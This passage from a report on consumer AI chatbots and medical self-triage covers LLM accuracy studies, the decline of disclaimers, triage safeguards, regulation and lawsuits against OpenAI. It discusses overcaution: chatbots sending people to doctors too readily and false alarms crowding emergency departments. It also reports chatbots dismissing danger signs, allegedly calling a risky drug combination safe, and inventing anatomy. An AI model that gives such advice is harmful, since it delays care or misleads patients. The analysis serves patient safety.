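Bertin, Branchi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Large Language Models in Providing Evidence-Based Patient Education*, ran a similar test early in 2025. Four gastroenterologists and two dietitians rated the answers that ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 gave to 20 questions. The weakest answers were about daily life with the disease. Advice on keeping gluten out of other food in a shared kitchen scored only 3.0 to 3.3 for accuracy. The dietitians marked answers about food much lower than the gastroenterologists did (3.1 to 3.5, against 4.2 to 4.6), which may help explain why Valitutti's panel, which had no dietitians, was happier with the advice on management.

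The Celiac Disease Foundation, an American charity, says the test by Bertin and colleagues found errors in 13–24% of responses. Those percentages are shares of the experts' individual ratings, so one doubtful answer could count up to six times. The experts agreed only slightly more often than chance on which answers contained misinformation, with kappa scores of 0.05 for ChatGPT-4, 0.10 for Claude and 0.19 for Gemini. The true share of wrong answers could be well above or below this range.

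One of the 20 questions, whether someone already on a gluten-free diet can still be tested, bears directly on delay. Bertin and colleagues do not single out its results as among the best or worst. But a person who asks it already suspects coeliac disease and knows that a test exists. Eighteen of the 20 questions name the disease and the other two mention gluten, so the study did not test whether the models would suggest coeliac disease without either cue.

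Two further studies also did not start from undiagnosed symptoms. *Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Providing Information* (Altinok, 2026) used 40 ready-made questions about coeliac disease in children, and *Leveraging large language models to inform paediatric chronic condition care* (2025) used 76 about coeliac disease and type 1 diabetes. No published test seems to have started from undiagnosed symptoms.

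Researchers could run such a test cheaply by sending current chatbots the woman's message in several wordings, many times each, and counting how many first replies mention coeliac disease, recommend the blood test and warn against giving up gluten beforehand. A reply that only mentioned the disease could be worse than one that did none of these things, because it might prompt her to give up gluten before being tested.

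### The charities' questionnaires

Coeliac UK already offers an online self-assessment with set questions based on the NICE guidelines. People who complete it get advice on whether to speak to a health professional about a test, and a letter to take to their GP. Coeliac Australia has a similar questionnaire.

The self-assessment does not diagnose anyone, so it need not suggest IBS or a change of diet. Like the nurse-line protocols Naved and Luo describe, it always gives the same advice for the same answers. The letter may help shorten the delay after the first visit. Coeliac UK describes a man called Tim who had pins and needles, gut pain and brain fog for 12 to 18 months while doctors misdiagnosed him. The self-assessment pointed to coeliac disease, and a test confirmed it after he moved to a new GP practice. The charity chose the story, and the new practice may have mattered more than the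 questionnaire.

The questionnaire can only help people who find it, and someone who thinks she is tired from work has no reason to visit a coeliac charity's website. She might well mention her tiredness to a chatbot, though. The chatbot could then ask how long the symptoms have lasted and whether a relative has the disease, and send her to the questionnaire or straight to a GP.

### Other slow conditions

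Several other diseases can also be mistaken for IBS. In *Diagnostic delay in symptomatic uncomplicated diverticular disease*, an Italian study of a condition in which small pouches in the bowel wall cause symptoms, 53% of patients who waited two years or more for a diagnosis had first been told they had IBS, compared with 14% of those who waited less. Inflammatory bowel disease can begin with similar complaints, and *Diagnostic delay in adult inflammatory bowel disease* (Cross, Saunders and colleagues, 2023) reviews how long adults wait for that diagnosis. Ovarian cancer can also start with persistent bloating, and a delay of months is far more dangerous for ovarian cancer than for coeliac disease.

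A chatbot could delay diagnosis of these diseases by attributing the symptoms to IBS or stress, but a gluten-free diet would not make the tests negative, as it can for coeliac disease. The closest parallel is a stomach infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Common acid-reducing drugs can make the breath and stool tests for it falsely negative, so doctors usually ask patients to stop taking the drugs for two weeks before testing. If a chatbot recommended these drugs for indigestion without mentioning this, they could relieve the symptom but cause a false negative.

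## Warnings, product safeguards and regulation

A warning to get tested before giving up gluten is useful because it addresses a specific decision before the person makes it. Most chatbot warnings are much more general, such as a notice that the system is not a doctor or can make mistakes. Companies have also tried to improve the advice, and several American states want the courts to force further changes.

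### Disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models include medical disclaimers in their answers. They compiled 500 commonly searched questions about symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they put each question to 17 models three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated outright that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor was not enough.

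| Year the models came out | Number of models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

These averages make the decline look steadier than it was. The 2022 figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. Without that model, the 2024 average would be about 1.3%, so most developers had almost stopped using disclaimers by then. Two of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never added one.

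Even when disclaimers were common overall, they were rare where a mistake would be most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but to only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medicines.

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer that reflects how serious the question is. Many chatbots still send people to doctors too readily, so the team's figures on disclaimers are not evidence that chatbots have stopped doing this. The team used the interface for software developers, so the count leaves out any permanent notice on a chatbot's website.

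The study measured whether disclaimers were present, not whether anyone followed them. Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to warnings and found that detailed ones lowered trust, but their comparison group also saw a short disclaimer, so the experiment can't show the effect of a disclaimer alone. In the Swiss stroke case, ChatGPT advised the man to tell his doctor, but he stayed at home.

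### Why a warning on every answer says nothing about any one answer

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. If all 100 carry the same warning, a user who sees the warning still faces a 20% chance of a wrong answer, exactly as before. In general,

P(wrong | warning) = P(wrong) × P(warning | wrong) ÷ P(warning).

When the warning always appears, the last two terms both equal 1 and cancel out. The warning may remind a new user that chatbots make mistakes, but it can't help them decide which answers to doubt.

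A selective warning could help. For example, if 20 of 100 answers were wrong, the warning might appear on 16 of those and on 16 of the 80 right ones. Half of the answers with a warning would then be wrong (16 of 32), compared with about 6% of those without one (4 of 68). Users would reasonably trust answers without a warning more, which would make the four wrong ones among them more dangerous.

It is hard to tell which answers need a warning. ChatGPT Health was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence would have been a poor guide. Developers could instead base warnings on the symptom. For example, any answer about a new headache could list signs that it may be dangerous, such as a sudden start or a stiff neck. Users can check for these signs even though they have no way to check whether the model has made a mistake.

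### Building triage into the conversation

A red-flag rule is a fixed instruction in the software around the model. For example, if a user reports a severe headache that peaked within a minute, the software shows advice to get emergency care, regardless of the model's draft reply. The rule protects users when a model identifies a danger sign but then dismisses it, as ChatGPT Health did with the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide.

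Such a rule can act only on what the user has typed. The Oxford participant whom GPT-4o told to lie down in a dark room had not said that the headache came on suddenly. The software must also recognise the symptom in everyday language ("it hit me like a hammer") and respond every time. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner did not always appear when it should have. The software should also check each new message, because otherwise the chatbot may explain a new symptom in a long conversation the same way it explained the old ones, as Winters alleges happened to him.

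Follow-up questions can supply missing information, and the most useful one to ask first is the one whose answer could change the advice most. If someone reports dizziness, asking whether they can speak and walk normally is more useful than asking how they slept, because it helps distinguish a possible stroke from the effects of a missed meal. Interviewing users made the chatbot in the Fitbit study more accurate, but it is unknown whether this also improves users' decisions.

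Once the chatbot has enough information, it should recommend one clear next step. Hua and colleagues cite a national survey in which only 12% of American adults had proficient health literacy and 36% had basic skills or less. Many readers will struggle with a reply that mixes home remedies, emergency warnings and questions, whereas "Ring your GP this morning and ask to be seen today" is easier to follow.

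The recommended step also has to be possible at the time. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night. Someone who asks at 11pm needs to know whether the problem can wait until the GP surgery opens and, if not, where to go.

The German trial by Kopka and colleagues is the best evidence here that triage advice can improve decisions, though it tested only written cases. Ada's advice helped but ChatGPT's did not, so clear advice is not enough if it is too cautious.

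Some illnesses get worse after the chat ends. Doctors prepare patients for this by explaining what change to look for, how soon to act and where to go, a practice called safety-netting. "See a doctor if it gets worse" is weak advice because it leaves the patient to decide what counts as worse. "If you can't keep water down by this evening, go to urgent care" is much harder to misread. Even precise instructions can fail, as the doctor's did in the Swiss stroke case.

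### A chatbot that follows flowcharts

*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a prototype that combines free conversation with fixed rules. The rules come from 100 flowcharts in a family medical guide that the American Medical Association published in 2011. Each flowchart is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in advice, such as self-care, an appointment or emergency care.

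The user first enters their age, sex and main concern, and one part of the system picks the chart whose description best matches them. If no chart fits, the system tells the user to seek medical attention. A second part classifies each reply as a clear yes, a clear no, uncertain or off the subject, and a third puts the next question into friendly language. The system moves on only after a clear yes or no, and the chart rather than the model determines the final advice. A doctor can therefore trace how the system reached its recommendation and edit a chart that leads to bad advice.

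Liu and colleagues tested the two main steps separately. The system picked the right chart for 84.66% of opening statements. It handled 99.10% of 37,200 simulated replies acceptably, counting cases where it was unsure and asked again.

The two steps have to work together. If a chart has eight questions and errors are independent, the chance of picking the right chart and handling every reply acceptably is

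0.8466 × 0.991⁸ ≈ 0.79.

The true success rate could be higher, because the wrong chart can still lead to the right advice. Liu and colleagues found that the system often confused charts for symptoms that occur together, such as chest pain and breathlessness, and either chart might direct a seriously ill person to hospital. But the prototype cannot detect or correct a wrong choice of chart.

The patients were simulated, with opening statements that four language models wrote from descriptions of the charts. This probably made the matching easier than it would be with real patients. Accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 90.6% depending on the model, and Liu and colleagues suspect that vaguer statements caused the lower scores. Real users are often vague, so accuracy for them may be no higher than the bottom of that range. The test also measured only whether the system followed the charts, not whether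 doctors would agree with the advice.

A simple search put the right chart among its top three matches 95.29% of the time, and Liu and colleagues suggest showing users those three as well as the recommended one. Users could then correct a bad match, but they would also have to do part of the triage themselves, and the Oxford participants were poor at choosing from a chatbot's suggestions.

A flowchart also takes more than one exchange to reach any advice, and many of the users Paruchuri and colleagues studied left after one.

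### What caution costs

Developers can reduce under-triage by making a chatbot recommend care more readily. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 20 were seriously ill, and the tool caught 18 of them while needlessly alarming 196 others. If a more cautious version caught 19 but alarmed 40% of the people who were well, it would raise 392 false alarms, which is 196 more for one additional case caught.

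The second tool might not even get more sick people to a doctor. If 90% of users act on the first tool's alarms, about 16 of the 20 seek care. If the extra false alarms make people sceptical and only 80% act on the second tool's alarms, about 15 do. None of the studies described here measured such a drop among chatbot users, but Hua and colleagues point to similar evidence from hospitals, where clinicians override many medication alerts.

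Needless visits can also harm other patients. Liu and colleagues report that nearly 40% of visits to American emergency departments are not urgent, and research cited by Hua and colleagues links emergency department crowding to delayed care and worse outcomes. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). If a cautious default led ChatGPT to send an extra 1 in 1,000 of them to an emergency department and a tenth of those went, there would be about 30,000 more visits a week worldwide.

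How cautious a chatbot should be depends on what it recommends, since an unnecessary blood test costs far less than an unnecessary night in an emergency department.

### What the companies do

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, published in January 2026, said the company did not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment. Executives repeated this in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that OpenAI pointed to its terms of service in response to the Winters lawsuit.

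OpenAI nonetheless trains its models for symptom questions. It says GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users get, has become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, asking for missing context and explaining uncertainty. To measure this, OpenAI had hundreds of doctors help write realistic conversations and lists of what a good answer should contain. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes scoring answers on accuracy, completeness, communication and whether they direct people to care appropriately. This tests more of what matters to a patient than exam questions do, but it doesn't measure what the reader does after getting the answer.

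OpenAI also monitors real conversations. Search Engine Journal reports that the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether that share fell from 10% to about 3% or from 0.1% to about 0.03%. A check for factual errors would also miss dangerous omissions, such as the one in the Swiss stroke case.

Health in ChatGPT lets American adults connect their medical records and Apple Health data. This could supply facts that a user forgets to mention, such as a low iron result in someone who complains of tiredness. The records may be incomplete or out of date, so OpenAI asks users to check them. During early testing, more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside the health area, so a safeguard that worked only there would have missed most of them. OpenAI then made connected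 data available throughout ChatGPT.

In October 2025, OpenAI banned the use of its tools for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, explains that users could still ask ChatGPT medical questions and that the change was mainly meant to limit the company's liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes Google's and Anthropic's terms as protecting those companies in a similar way.

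OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. They forbid people to build or offer AI tools that give others medical advice without involving a professional, or to imply that an AI has professional credentials. They also forbid automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash breaks none of these rules. A small company whose symptom chatbot uses OpenAI's models might have to involve a doctor, while ChatGPT can answer the same questions about symptoms without one.

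Anthropic's usage policy also treats medical guidance as a high-risk use and requires companies that offer it to consumers to have a qualified professional review the output. When Anthropic let American users connect health records to Claude in January 2026, it said Claude would acknowledge uncertainty, add disclaimers suited to the context and refer people to professionals. Like OpenAI's statements, this statement describes how the company wants its model to behave and is not evidence of what users do.

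In January 2026, the Guardian investigated AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results. It found one that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, the opposite of what specialists recommend. Another gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for differences such as age and sex. Google then stopped showing summaries for some of the liver searches. Blocking individual searches works poorly because people can ask the same question in many ways, and the Guardian found that slightly different wording still brought the summaries up.

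### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

In the United States, the EU and the UK, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. Device law normally applies to a program offered for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, but not to one offered for writing emails and answering general questions, even if many customers ask it about chest pain.

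This approach makes sense because a rule based only on how people use a product could classify search engines and medical encyclopaedias as medical devices. But the approach also gives companies a reason to say that their products don't diagnose. A firm that sells a symptom checker may have to prove that it is safe, while a general-purpose chatbot can give similar advice without the same proof.

A disclaimer alone does not settle whether a chatbot is a medical device. Under EU law, a product's intended purpose is determined from its label, its instructions and the maker's promotional statements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also consider a product's design and how a company distributes it. In its software guidance, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) rejects general disclaimers from companies that make or imply medical claims elsewhere. A regulator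 could therefore ask whether promoting a chatbot's ability to recognise when someone needs urgent care amounts to a medical claim.

Under EU rules, an outside body must assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions before it can be sold. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from medical device rules, but only if its users are health professionals. However, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce those rules against some low-risk symptom checkers, including tools that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. In January 2026, it loosened its guidance on decision support and wellness products.

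In 2023, the MHRA considered a general-purpose language model unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims for it, but likely to be one if a developer adapted it for a medical purpose or directed it towards one. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

OpenAI left the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area out of early access to ChatGPT Health, as Medical Economics (2026) reported, and launched its successor only in the United States. Medical device rules and privacy law may both have contributed. The exclusion did little to protect people in those places, because they could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms.

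### The Iowa lawsuit and the ECRI ranking

American states have turned to consumer protection law, which doesn't require them to show that a chatbot is a medical device. On 14 October 2026, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued OpenAI under the state's Consumer Fraud Act. In her petition, she accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). She also alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

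Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits at the same time. Florida had made a similar allegation about medical advice in June, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bird told reporters that suing separately let each attorney general use their own state's law. According to Carolino's *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (2026), Iowa and the three states that joined its announcement want the courts to make OpenAI comply with their consumer laws and stop conduct they call dangerous.

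OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also called for policies that cover the whole industry. All the allegations may predate a version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). However, the states said it was far from clear that the current ChatGPT was less dangerous.

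The lawsuits may do little to settle whether chatbots delay diagnosis. One case in Iowa's petition concerns a teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a combination of drugs was safe, which is a different error from misjudging a symptom. A consumer fraud case also depends largely on whether the company misled people about safety, so a court could rule for Iowa without deciding how often the medical advice is wrong. A remedy that only added warnings would rely on one of the least proven safeguards.

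ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. A sudden loss of access to electronic systems and patient records ranked second. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts while sounding like experts.

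ECRI's ranking is an expert judgement about which problems need attention, not a count of injuries. It draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and ECRI's own tests of medical devices. In its most detailed example, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode over a patient's shoulder blade during electrosurgery, which could cause burns. A surgical team is much more likely than a patient to ask about this, so the example has little to do with self-diagnosis. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI tested only general chatbots and left out health products such as ChatGPT Health, so the ranking can't show whether the specialised products are safer.

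### Testing with the public before release

Bean and colleagues, who ran the Oxford experiment, recommend testing medical chatbots with human users before companies release them. Their results strongly support this, because neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do. A company that relies on those tests could release a model that answers doctors' questions very well but doesn't help the public much.

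One objection to requiring trials before release is that people without a doctor may get no help while a company runs them. OpenAI executives emphasized poor access to care at their July briefing. The objection is strongest if a chatbot helps people more than what they would otherwise use, which it didn't in the Oxford experiment. A newer chatbot may well help more, but showing this would require the same kind of test.

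Cost is a weaker objection, at least for experiments with written scenarios. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version lowers correct care decisions from 43% to 38%. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop, it needs about

7.84 × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.38 × 0.62) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,500

answers for each version. With two scenarios per person, that is roughly 1,500 people in total. At the Oxford rate of £2.25 each, their payments would come to less than £3,500. Staff and analysis would cost more, and the sample would have to grow if each person's two answers were alike, but the total would still be small for a large AI company. Trials that follow real patients for months cost far more, and detecting rare harms takes many thousands of people.

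Frequent model updates make safety testing difficult. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. The Oxford team took about eight weeks to collect its data, and much longer to publish, so a similar study might finish collecting data on one model just as the next was released. A company could test each major version faster by keeping volunteers and unpublished scenarios ready for a short experiment. It could also release a new version to a small random group of users first and compare their decisions with those of other users.

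OpenAI released ChatGPT Health to a limited group before the wider launch, and doctors tested the later product extensively. The July announcement describes what early users liked and where they had their conversations, but not whether they sought the right care.

Outside researchers could fill some of the gap, but the wording of OpenAI's rules may discourage them. The company prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but permits research, evaluation and benchmarking within its policies. A hospital team that wants to repeat the Mount Sinai test might reasonably be unsure which rule applies.

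### Advice for users

The errors in these studies suggest ways to use a chatbot more safely, although none of the studies tested this advice as a whole.

Symptoms that need an ambulance rather than a chatbot include chest pain, trouble breathing, sudden weakness on one side, trouble speaking, sudden loss of vision and a sudden, severe headache. Stroke symptoms that have passed still need urgent care. A doctor's instructions about when to come back should take priority over a chatbot's reassurance.

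For less urgent problems, it helps to tell the chatbot when the symptom began, whether it came on suddenly and whether it is getting worse. It also helps to mention symptoms that seem unrelated, as well as the user's age, medicines, any pregnancy and recent operations. Asking the chatbot what else it needs to know before it gives advice may bring out these details.

An open question is safer than one that suggests the answer the user hopes for, such as "Could this be stress?" It is better to ask which serious causes would fit the symptoms, where and how soon to get help, and what change would make the problem more urgent. In the Swiss case, ChatGPT gave better advice when the doctors asked it directly about stroke.

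ECRI advises people to verify a chatbot's information with a knowledgeable source. That could be a pharmacist, a nurse helpline or a GP. A national health service website is also useful if the user looks up the symptom rather than the diagnosis the chatbot suggested. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor check because it may repeat its mistake.

Nobody should stop a prescribed medicine on a chatbot's advice alone, and anyone who suspects coeliac disease should keep eating gluten until the tests are complete. People whose symptoms persist or keep coming back should not put off an appointment because a chatbot reassured them earlier. At the appointment, they should describe the symptoms afresh before mentioning the chatbot's explanation. They can then show the doctor the conversation, including what they typed.
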